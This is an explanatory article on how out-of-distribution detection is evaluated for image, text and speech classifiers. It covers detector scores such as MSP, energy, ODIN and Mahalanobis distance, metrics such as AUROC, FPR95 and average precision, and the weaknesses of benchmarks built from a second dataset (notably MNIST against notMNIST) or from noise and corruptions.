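# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks built from a second dataset or artificial distortions, and why their results are too simple

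## How out-of-distribution detection is defined and scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the data the model was trained on. Ordinary image classifiers need it because they divide a total probability of 100% among a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". They often assign nearly all of the probability to one class even when the input belongs to none. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. On average, the network assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

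The same failure can occur with more ordinary inputs than noise. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a model trained to recognise certain skin lesions. Once a clinic starts using it, the model may receive photographs of another skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it will still classify them as one of the lesions it learned. Such errors come from what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes as the closed-set assumption, the tacit premise that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist.

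### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) define the detection task formally in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. A network learns from images drawn from a distribution P and is then shown a mixture of new images from P and images from another distribution Q. The detector must decide whether each image came from P.

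This definition is hard to apply because nobody can write down P for, say, photographs of dogs, and any two collections of photographs differ somehow. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a suite of standard tests, remarked that even the field's founding papers never specified how different Q has to be from P. Their definition requires nearly all of Q's probability to fall in a region where P has practically none. Photographs of cars meet that condition relative to a dataset of labelled animals.

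In practice, researchers usually classify a shift by whether it changes the correct label. Semantic shift changes what an image shows, typically by introducing a class absent from training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels. In the paper's example, the training photographs show dogs sitting in front of grass, and the new photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog".

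Covariate shift and semantic shift are hard to separate. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes covariate shift as a change in only the distribution of inputs, P(X), and semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, P(Y), which also changes P(X). Images of new classes will therefore look different too, and a detector that flags them may be responding to their appearance rather than their class. Most work in the field targets semantic shift, but researchers disagree about whether a detector should also flag covariate shift.

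Whether a change is semantic depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, imagine a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but the strange surroundings should not matter to a model that identifies the object in the foreground.

Researchers also call OOD test sets near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they barely resemble it. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects as near-OOD, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. They could find no clear ordering by meaning for ImageNet, which has a thousand diverse classes, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them and called the harder ones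 near-OOD.

Different rules for separating near-OOD from far-OOD can classify the same pair of datasets differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the same suite, near-OOD sets have semantic shift only, while far-OOD sets also have an obviously different style. That rule makes Fashion-MNIST (grey pictures of clothing) near-OOD for MNIST (the standard handwritten digits), because the backgrounds look alike. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures how readily trained classifiers confuse the OOD images with ID classes, and classifies the same pair as far-OOD.

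### Detector scores

A detector usually sits on top of an existing classifier. It computes one number for each input, the detector score, and flags the input as OOD if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Most of the common scores start from the logits, the raw numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$ that the network's last layer produces, one for each of its N classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The baseline score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest of these:

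$$\mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_i \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp f_j(x)}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability as a score after finding that softmax probabilities, though misleading as measures of confidence, tend to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID ones. Even if a digit classifier assigns a probability of 91% to noise, the score can still separate noise from real digits if the digits receive higher probabilities.

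The maximum logit score skips the division and takes the largest $f_i(x)$. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* because MSP works poorly when many classes are similar. For an ordinary photograph of a dog, the model may split the probability among several similar breeds, and the low maximum then makes the photograph look unfamiliar. Dropping the division made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but a large difference on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, so the problem had not been visible on small benchmarks.

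The energy score combines all the logits into $E(x) = -\log \sum_i \exp f_i(x)$, and low energy indicates a familiar input. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show a CIFAR-10 classifier that gave a CIFAR-10 test image an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. The logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so adding the two partly cancels the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

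ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$S(x;T)=\max_i\,\mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{f_1(x)}{T},\dots,\frac{f_N(x)}{T}\right)$$

$$\tilde{x}=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

The detector score $S(\tilde{x};T)$ is the highest class probability at temperature T after the pixel shift. In one run, T was 1000 and ε, the size of the shift, was 0.0012. A temperature this high makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the score depends roughly on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. The pixel shift helps because it can affect ID images more strongly than OOD images.

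The Mahalanobis score uses the network's internal features, the numbers its hidden layers compute, instead of its class probabilities. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) model each class as a Gaussian distribution centered on the average features of its training images, with the same shape for every class. An input's score depends on its distance to the nearest class average, with each direction scaled by how much the features vary within classes in that direction. The full version also makes a small change to the input's pixels, as ODIN does, and combines the distances from several layers.

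*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), an audit of detectors for models that match images with text, still includes MSP, maximum logit, energy and Mahalanobis distance in its comparison.

### The second-dataset test

To find out whether a score works, researchers need inputs that they can safely call OOD. The usual solution, which Hendrycks and Gimpel made standard, is to borrow them from another dataset:

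1. Choose a labelled dataset as ID and train a classifier on its training images. For CIFAR-10 there are 50,000 of them.
2. Choose a second dataset with different classes, and take out any images that show ID classes after all. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, before testing CIFAR-10 classifiers on it.
3. Crop or shrink the images of the second dataset to the size that the classifier expects.
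4. Run the classifier on the ID test images, which played no part in training, and on the OOD images, and compute the detector score for each.
5. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups, then repeat with other OOD datasets.

Whoever builds the test thus decides beforehand what is ID and what is OOD. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes this practice across the field. Each borrowed image counts as OOD because of the collection it came from. If step 2 misses some images, the nominally OOD set is contaminated with pictures of ID classes, and a detector that sensibly accepts them is penalized. A detector also gets credit for picking up any difference between the two collections, including differences in how people gathered and processed the files.

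A held-out-class test needs only one dataset. Researchers remove some of its classes from training and use those as OOD. This is the usual practice in the neighbouring field of open-set recognition, where a model trains on K of a dataset's N classes and is then tested on all N (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

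### AUROC, FPR95 and average precision

The scores of ID and OOD inputs nearly always overlap. Valdenegro-Toro shows this with a digit classifier that has very high confidence on some clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and fairly low confidence on some digits. Because of this overlap, a threshold that catches more OOD inputs also flags more ID inputs by mistake.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which 80–90% is good and anything above 90% is excellent. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that even 100% means only that at least one threshold separates the ID and OOD test images perfectly,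 and that the gap between their scores may be very narrow.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. It can look far worse than the AUROC computed from the same scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied ODIN to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with one threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, the AUROC was 99.1% and the detector missed 4.3% of the OOD images. With house numbers, the AUROC was 89.9%, just below "excellent", but the detector missed 50.9%.

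The meaning of "false positive rate" depends on which class is treated as positive. In the definition above, ID inputs are the positives, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use it this way. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. As Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warned, these are two different metrics under one name, and some papers don't state which class they treat as positive. Papers from 2026 still differ. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* treats ID as the positive class, while *What Information Matters?*, on OOD detection in graph data, defines FPR95 as the share of ID samples flagged.

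The choice of positive class does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice matters in practice for FPR95. If ID is the positive class, a developer can use ID data alone to find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. The threshold that detects 95% of OOD inputs changes with each OOD dataset, and a developer seldom knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. The two versions give the same result when FPR95 is exactly 5%, because a single threshold then classifies 95% of each group correctly.

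Average precision, which many papers report as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), concerns the quality of the alarms. With OOD inputs as positives, precision is the share of alarms that are genuine and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches. One lowers the bar for an alarm step by step, and at each step k weights the precision by the gain in recall:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_k \mathrm{precision}_k\,(\mathrm{recall}_k-\mathrm{recall}_{k-1})$$

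If a detector ranks ten inputs from most to least suspicious and the three OOD inputs land in places 1, 3 and 6, the precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. Each OOD input adds a third to the recall, so the average precision is the mean of these three values, about 72%. The AUROC of the same ranking is 81%. On a large test set, random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of positives, so the chance level changes with that share.

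### When OOD inputs are rare

The mix matters because most test sets contain far more OOD inputs than a working system is likely to meet. Take a system that receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, and a detector with an FPR95 of 5%. The detector flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which makes 495 false alarms, and catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs. Of its 590 alarms, 95 are genuine, a precision of about 16%. A balanced test of the same size gives a very different impression of the same detector:

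| Share of inputs that are OOD | ID inputs | OOD inputs | False alarms | OOD inputs caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 100 | 495 | 95 | 16% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 4,750 | 95% |

FPR95 is 5% in both rows, and the AUROC is also the same. Both metrics are calculated from proportions within each group, so they don't depend on the sizes of the groups. But those sizes matter to the staff who have to check the flagged inputs. For half of the alarms to be genuine in the 1% case, with 95 OOD inputs still caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

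This is why Ahmed and Courville prefer average precision. They assume that the anomalies of practical interest are rare, so they build their tests with far more normal images than anomalous ones and don't use AUROC, which they say would be too optimistic. *What Information Matters?* gives the same warning but reports AUROC alongside the other metrics. However, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, it can be used to compare test sets in which that proportion differs. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, recommends AUROC as the main measure and the area under the precision-recall curve as a secondary check.

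Average precision (AUPR) gives a more accurate measure of a detector's performance only if the test set has a realistic ratio of OOD to ID inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on scene photographs, they used about two OOD images for every ID image. With the OOD images as positives, their detector reached an AUPR of 97%, but random guessing would have reached 67%. With the ID images as positives, the same detector scores gave an AUPR of 89%, compared with 33% for guessing.

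## Digits against letters: the protocol set in 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel took most of their OOD test data from existing classification datasets. Earlier anomaly data were often poor or proprietary, but anyone could download MNIST or CIFAR-10 and repeat the test with a new detector score.

### The image tests

For the MNIST test, they trained a small network with three layers of 256 neurons on 60,000 handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.7% of the 10,000 test digits. Those test digits served as the ID images, and apart from noise there were three OOD sets. With MSP as the detector score, the AUROCs were:

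- 96% against Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets
- 85% against notMNIST, which consists of letters in printed typefaces
- 95% against CIFAR-10 photographs, resized and converted to grey

A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 95% against photographs from SUN, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, and a classifier for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 reached 91%.

The weakest result is for printed letters, which no person would take for handwritten digits. The network's top probability averaged 92% on these letters, compared with 86% on the real digits it misclassified. One likely reason is that MSP is low only when no single class stands out. A printed B may resemble an 8 far more than any other digit, in which case its MSP will be high even though it is not a digit.

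The same paper contains a detector that almost solved the MNIST tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the classifier a decoder that learned to reconstruct the input image. They then trained a further component to tell clean digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. In a rerun where MSP scored 87% against notMNIST, this "abnormality module" scored 100%, after rounding, against all three sets of real images, although it was trained without letters or photographs. The MNIST tests therefore left little room to measure progress from the start.

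### The text tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested MSP on text because they suspected that results from images alone might not transfer. They used a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, several classifiers that sort documents by topic, and a part-of-speech tagger. The out-of-distribution examples came from topics held out of training for the topic classifiers, and from a second dataset for the other models.

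| Training text | OOD text | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews by amateurs (IMDB) | Product reviews | 95% |
| Film reviews by amateurs (IMDB) | Snippets from professional film reviews | 94% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
| 6 Reuters news topics | 2 other Reuters topics | 92% |
| 40 Reuters news topics | 12 other Reuters topics | 95% |
| *Wall Street Journal* articles | Tweets | 80% |
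| *Wall Street Journal* articles | Weblogs | 61% |

The cleanest comparison in the table is between tweets and weblogs, because both rows use the same tagger and ID text. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain the gap by style, since weblogs read more like newspaper articles than tweets do. This fits the view that OOD data are harder to detect when they are closer to the training data. But the tagger works word by word, and bloggers use most words as journalists would. For those words there is arguably nothing to detect, so the 61% result may reflect the test as much as the detector.

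The held-out topics fit the pattern less well. In these tests the OOD documents come from the same collection as the training documents, which should make them hard to detect, yet the Reuters results are as good as those for film and product reviews. Newsgroups scored 20 points lower than the larger Reuters test, and classifier accuracy can't explain the gap, because the error rates were nearly equal (7.3% and 7.6%). However, the two classifiers had different designs, and the newsgroup topics may share more vocabulary. The Reuters figures are probably also less precise, because few of the test stories were OOD and some topics in the larger set have only three stories.

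The table shows that unfamiliar topics from the same collection are sometimes easy to detect, and that text from another source is sometimes hard to detect. It can't show how much of a high score on a second dataset comes from the new content and how much from the new source. Separating the two would require testing the same classifier on new topics from the old source and on old topics from a new source, which none of these tests does.

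### When the second dataset shows the same classes

The film-review test rewards a detector for flagging snippets from professional critics' reviews. These snippets are still positive or negative, though, so a good sentiment classifier should be able to label them.

The same problem arises when researchers train on MNIST and use another set of digits as the OOD data. USPS contains handwritten digits from another source and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, but both show the digits 0 to 9. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) treats such sets as OOD to study how detection depends on the similarity between the datasets. These include SEMEION, whose handwritten digits differ from MNIST mainly in having no empty margin, and SVHN, converted to grey and shrunk to the size of MNIST images. A detector based on dropout, which switches off random neurons and measures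 how much the predictions vary, scored about 98% at telling the SVHN digits from MNIST digits.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a model should generalise beyond its training data. A digit in a new style still belongs to a known class, so by this standard it should count as ID, and flagging it as OOD is a false alarm. They tested a network trained on MNIST, using the 10,000 MNIST test digits, 9,298 digits from USPS and 26,032 from SVHN as ID, and kept notMNIST among the OOD sets. The AUROC of MSP against notMNIST was 88.8% with only the MNIST digits as ID, but 32.5% after the USPS and SVHN digits were added. The AUROC of ODIN fell from 89.9% to 29.0%.

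An AUROC far below 50% means that the detector ranks the images in the wrong order. MNIST digits make up only 22% of the enlarged ID set. If the network was the same in both tests, MSP must have scored about 17% on the added digits alone, since

$$0.22\times 88.8\%+0.78\times 17\%\approx 32.5\%$$

In about five of every six random pairs of a printed letter and a digit from USPS or SVHN, MSP ranked the letter as more familiar.

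Kaur, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs*, give an example in which flagging is harder to defend. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST digits blended over patches of colour photographs, except for about 3% of the training images, which had coloured digits on coloured backgrounds. The classifier labelled 91% of new images of this rarer type correctly, about the same share as for the common type. Even so, MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and a fourth detector tended to rate them as less familiar than the test images as a whole. Kaur and colleagues propose judging inputs against an "intended distribution", which covers everything that shows a training class, whatever the background.

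Their own detector separates the digit from its background and converts the result to black and white. It then compares this image with one reference picture of each digit and flags the input if none is similar enough. It flagged only 3% of the rarer type. Against clothing from Fashion-MNIST its AUROC was 84%, compared with 86% for the Mahalanobis score, so ignoring colour and background did little harm there.

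However, a detector can be right to flag an image from a known class. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, describe an oddly written 5 that a digit classifier labelled as 0. Their detector flagged it, and they count this as correct, although 5 was among the training classes. People who rely on the classifier would presumably agree, because it had misread the digit.

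Whether a detector should flag the second set of digits therefore depends on how accurately the classifier labels them. Flagging them prevents errors if the classifier gets most of them wrong, but makes it less useful for no gain if it labels nearly all of them correctly. A network trained only on tidy white digits may well fail on photographs of house numbers, which weakens the case for counting all of SVHN as ID. A fair test with a second digit set would report the classifier's accuracy on that set next to the AUROC.

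The MNIST benchmark in *OpenOOD* doesn't test whether a detector accepts digits from other sources. It excludes USPS and SVHN from the OOD sets because they share labels with the training data, but it doesn't add them to the ID set either. Rejecting every digit from another source therefore wouldn't lower a detector's score. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues count images of known classes in a new style as ID, but only in a separate "full-spectrum" evaluation on ImageNet.

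### Why MNIST is an easy case

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Most MNIST pixels are black background, and the digits are centred and similar in size. Because the in-distribution images vary so little, almost any other dataset differs from them in simple ways, such as the share of bright pixels or the thickness of the lines.

Yang and colleagues measured how far such simple differences go. The first layer of their network applies a set of small filters, each of which produces a map of its responses across the image. For each filter c, they kept only the mean and the standard deviation of its responses z over the H × W positions in the map:

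$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}z_{c,h,w}\qquad \sigma_c=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left(z_{c,h,w}-\mu_c\right)^2}$$

If a filter responds to vertical edges, for example, its mean reflects how much vertical edge the image contains but not where, so most of the information about the shape of a digit or letter is lost. Yang and colleagues fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to these numbers for the training digits and used the probability of a new image under that mixture as its detector score.

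With only MNIST digits as ID, this score had an AUROC of 99.8% and an FPR95 of 0.8% against notMNIST, compared with 88.8% and 43.1% for MSP. Against clothing, textures, scenes and two sets of object photographs, its AUROC was at least 99.9%. To get these results, the authors fine-tuned the network to make these statistics more uniform for real digits and to push those of artificially altered digits away. Even so, a detector with very little information about what an image shows can get a nearly perfect score on the standard MNIST tests.

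The tests can also penalise a detector for disregarding style. Yang and colleagues built one, called SEM, that subtracts the style score from a score based on the network's final features:

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x)=\log p(x)-\log p(x_n)$$

Here $x$ stands for the final features and $x_n$ for the means and standard deviations from the first layer. When USPS and SVHN digits counted as ID, SEM had an AUROC of 96.7% against notMNIST, compared with 32.5% for MSP. But on the standard test with textures as OOD, MSP scored 99.3% and SEM only 77.3%. Anyone choosing between them by the texture test would pick MSP, even though it usually ranks printed letters as more in-distribution than real digits.

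### What replaced MNIST and where it remains

Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that later evaluations need not use their exact datasets, and recommended a variety of tasks, including text. Zhang and colleagues later reviewed more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in the choice of ID and OOD sets, which made it hard to compare methods. According to *OpenOOD*, some papers reported results only for datasets on which their methods did well.

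That first version of the suite kept MNIST as one of four ID sets for OOD detection, although the accompanying paper called it a toy dataset. The results show that a good score on MNIST is a poor guide to performance on other data. On the near-OOD sets for MNIST, the Mahalanobis score did better than MSP, with an average AUROC of 98.0% against 91.5%. On those for CIFAR-10, MSP did better, with 86.9% against 66.5%. For CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score was close to guessing, at 51.4%.

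In v1.5, Zhang and colleagues dropped MNIST as an ID set. They argued that large datasets matter more than small ones such as MNIST and CIFAR. The four ID sets are now CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the full ImageNet, and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset that takes less computing power.

MNIST stayed in the suite as a far-OOD set for the two CIFAR benchmarks, so new papers that follow the protocol still use its digits. One example is *AOE* (2026), which presents a method that trains with examples of unfamiliar images. The digits are not always easy to detect. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), MSP on a CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC of 76.8% against MNIST digits and 78.0% against CIFAR-10 photographs, even though the digits look nothing like the training images and the photographs show similar objects. A score based on the distance to the nearest training examples reached 91.3% on the digits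 and 74.0% on the photographs.

MNIST is also still used as training data, mostly in small experiments and teaching. Valdenegro-Toro lists MNIST against Fashion-MNIST among the common pairs for basic research. Stoica and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR and ImageNet-200, and used MNIST only to illustrate the explanations their detector produces for its decisions. They trained on the digits 0 to 5 and treated 6 to 9 as OOD, which gave an AUROC of 89.2%.

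Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, use MNIST to study what happens when training data are scarce, as they often are in medical imaging. They compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages the predictions of 500 networks drawn from those ranges. The detector score was the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. These were the AUROCs:

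| Training digits | Omniglot, ordinary network | Omniglot, Bayesian network | notMNIST, ordinary network | notMNIST, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.5% | 99.1% | 54.2% | 85.7% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 99.7% | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| 5,000 | 71.7% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 93.2% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel had found Omniglot easy to detect, with an AUROC of 96% for a network trained on all 60,000 digits. When trained on 500 digits, the ordinary network still classified 84% of the test digits correctly, but when an Omniglot character was paired at random with a real digit, its probabilities were more concentrated for the character about 85% of the time. The same network's outputs could still be used to separate the two sets, since a score based on the distance between an image's logits and those of the training digits reached an AUROC of 99.1%. The difficulty of a pair of datasets therefore depends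 heavily on the classifier and the detector score, even for images this simple.

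## Noise, blur and other artificial distortions

Researchers can also generate unfamiliar inputs instead of taking them from another dataset. This takes almost no effort and avoids contamination, since random pixels cannot show a known class. But people use the word "noise" for two different tests. In one, the whole image is random, so no label could be right and a detector should always flag it. In the other, researchers distort a real photograph with noise, blur, lower contrast or compression. This is normally a covariate shift, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag it.

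### Images of pure noise

Liang and colleagues generated 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 of Gaussian noise. For uniform noise, they drew the red, green and blue values of every pixel independently from the range 0 to 1. For Gaussian noise, they drew each value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clipped it to the same range. About 31% of the values fall below 0 and another 31% above 1, so clipping sets most values to either 0 or 1. Gaussian noise can be much milder in other studies. In *In or Out?*, a study of test sets for ImageNet classifiers, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) used standard deviations from 0.05, which produces an almost plain grey image, to 0.5.

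Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave Gaussian noise an average top probability of 91%, but MSP still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%. For uniform noise, the AUROC was 99%. With their CIFAR-100 classifier, Gaussian noise was slightly harder to detect than photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 88% for the noise and 91% for the scenes. The classifier's top probability averaged 77% on the noise and 56% on the scenes.

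Liang and colleagues tested MSP on DenseNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100. Against Gaussian noise, MSP had an AUROC of 81.8%, which counts as good on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. But its FPR95 was 95.4%, meaning that the threshold that accepted 95% of the real images also accepted 95.4% of the noise images.

This is probably because a network responds to all noise images in nearly the same way, so their scores fall in a narrow band. If that band lies below the scores of most real images but above the lowest 5%, the AUROC will be fairly high but the FPR95 will be very poor. A modest change to the detector can then move the whole band below the threshold. ODIN reduced the FPR95 from 95.4% to 0.2% on Gaussian noise and from 88.3% to 0.5% on uniform noise. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings for each kind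 of noise using 1,000 other images of the same kind.

### Why a fix for noise says little about new classes

Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested them on the remaining 20 as well as on noise. These were the FPR95 values before and after they replaced MSP with ODIN:

| Network | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | 20 unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 98.5% → 1.2% | 100.0% → 0.9% | 84.1% → 81.1% |
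| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 100.0% → 0.4% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 80.4% → 78.3% |
| Wide ResNet, 40 narrower layers | 99.7% → 10.7% | 99.7% → 48.6% | 82.4% → 78.4% |

For the first two networks, ODIN went from missing practically all of the noise to missing almost none, but it still accepted about four in five images of unseen classes. For the third network, it missed nearly half of the uniform noise, so even the fix for noise is unreliable.

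Noise differs from photographs in ways unrelated to class. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, whereas neighbouring values in uniform noise differ on average by a third of the full range. A short program that measured only the differences between neighbouring pixels could tell noise from photographs without any trained network. It would be useless for detecting unseen classes, because a photograph of an unfamiliar animal has the same smooth surfaces and sharp edges as one of a familiar animal.

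ODIN's pixel shift probably runs into a similar limit. For a small shift ε, its effect on the score is approximately

$$\log S(\tilde{x};T)\approx \log S(x;T)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\rVert_1$$

The last term measures how much small changes in the pixels affect the score. Liang and colleagues found that it tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most of their OOD images, which is why the shift helps. Images from a held-out class come from the same collection as the training images and contain similar shapes and textures. If the network responds similarly to both, the shift will raise both sets of scores by about the same amount.

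### Noise as a pass-or-fail test

Artificial images are still useful for finding specific faults in a detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues call them "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program. They provide 17 sets of 400 images each, to go with a separate collection of natural photographs called NINCO:

- four sets of random pixels, one of which shuffles the pixels of real ImageNet photographs
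- four sets of blank images: black, white, shades of grey, and single colours
- four sets of coloured stripes
- five sets of smooth patterns, made mostly by blurring noise

A detector fails a test if its FPR95 on that set exceeds 10%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures next to the average result on natural images, and keeping the artificial sets out of that average. They expect any good detector to pass all 17 tests, so including the sets would mostly make the average look better. Averaging could also hide a serious fault, such as accepting a fifth of all single-colour images, because one bad result hardly changes a mean over dozens of image types. Blank images occur in practice, for example when a camera breaks or something covers the lens.

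Bitterwolf and colleagues combined a range of detector scores with 26 ImageNet classifiers, and many of the resulting detectors failed. The Mahalanobis score failed several tests with at least 21 of the classifiers, as did two related scores, relative Mahalanobis and ViM. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all training images. ViM measures how much of an image's features lies outside the directions in which the training images mostly vary. With one version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white, grey and single-colour image. MSP rejected all of these but accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes.

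The number of failures depended heavily on the classifier:

| Classifier | Tests failed with MSP | With Mahalanobis | With ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B, 384 pixels) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| BiT-m | 11 | 0 | 0 |

All four classifiers were trained on a larger image collection as well as ImageNet. The Mahalanobis score performed poorly with EfficientNet-B7 but well with BiT-m, so a result for the score means little without the name of the classifier.

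A detector that does well on natural photographs can still fail the unit tests. Relative Mahalanobis was among the most consistent scores on NINCO's photographs but did poorly on the unit tests, which supports reporting the two results separately. Failing on black images is a good reason to reject a detector or add a simple check for blank inputs, but passing is no evidence that the detector will flag a new species.

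### Distorted versions of real images

The standard distorted photographs are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 distortions to the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 and the validation images of ImageNet:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
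- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital changes:** contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 distortions comes in five levels of severity, so every original image has 75 distorted copies. The designers picked the settings for each distortion separately, so the levels don't share a common scale. For Gaussian noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C but only from 0.04 to 0.10 in CIFAR-10-C. The strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than the second level in ImageNet-C.

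Hendrycks and Dietterich designed these datasets to test whether classifiers still give the original label when an image is distorted. Using the same images as an OOD set instead rewards a detector for rejecting images that a robust classifier would label correctly.

### Whether a detector should flag them

As with digits from a second source, flagging a distorted image is useful if the classifier mislabels it and a false alarm if the classifier labels it correctly. A test that counts every distorted image as OOD scores both flags as correct.

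Two speech experiments by Hendrycks and Gimpel show how much this matters. They mixed recordings of spoken English with background noise at 30% volume, from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. People could still hear the speakers clearly. The first speech recogniser made more than twice as many errors on the noisy recordings as on the clean ones, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 98–100%, depending on the noise.

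Noise affected the second recogniser, which had a different design, much less. It misclassified 29.7% of short stretches of sound in the clean recordings and 30.4% in the noisy ones. With this recogniser, MSP scored only 68–94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's "abnormality module", trained to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise, scored 95–100%, which they present as an improvement.

Out of 1,000 stretches of noisy sound, the second recogniser gets about 696 right and 304 wrong, and it would get about 297 wrong even without the noise. Rejecting all the noisy sound would discard 696 correct answers to avoid about seven additional errors, and it is hard to see how that benefits someone who only wants correct transcriptions. MSP's AUROC is lower partly because the noise barely affected the recogniser.

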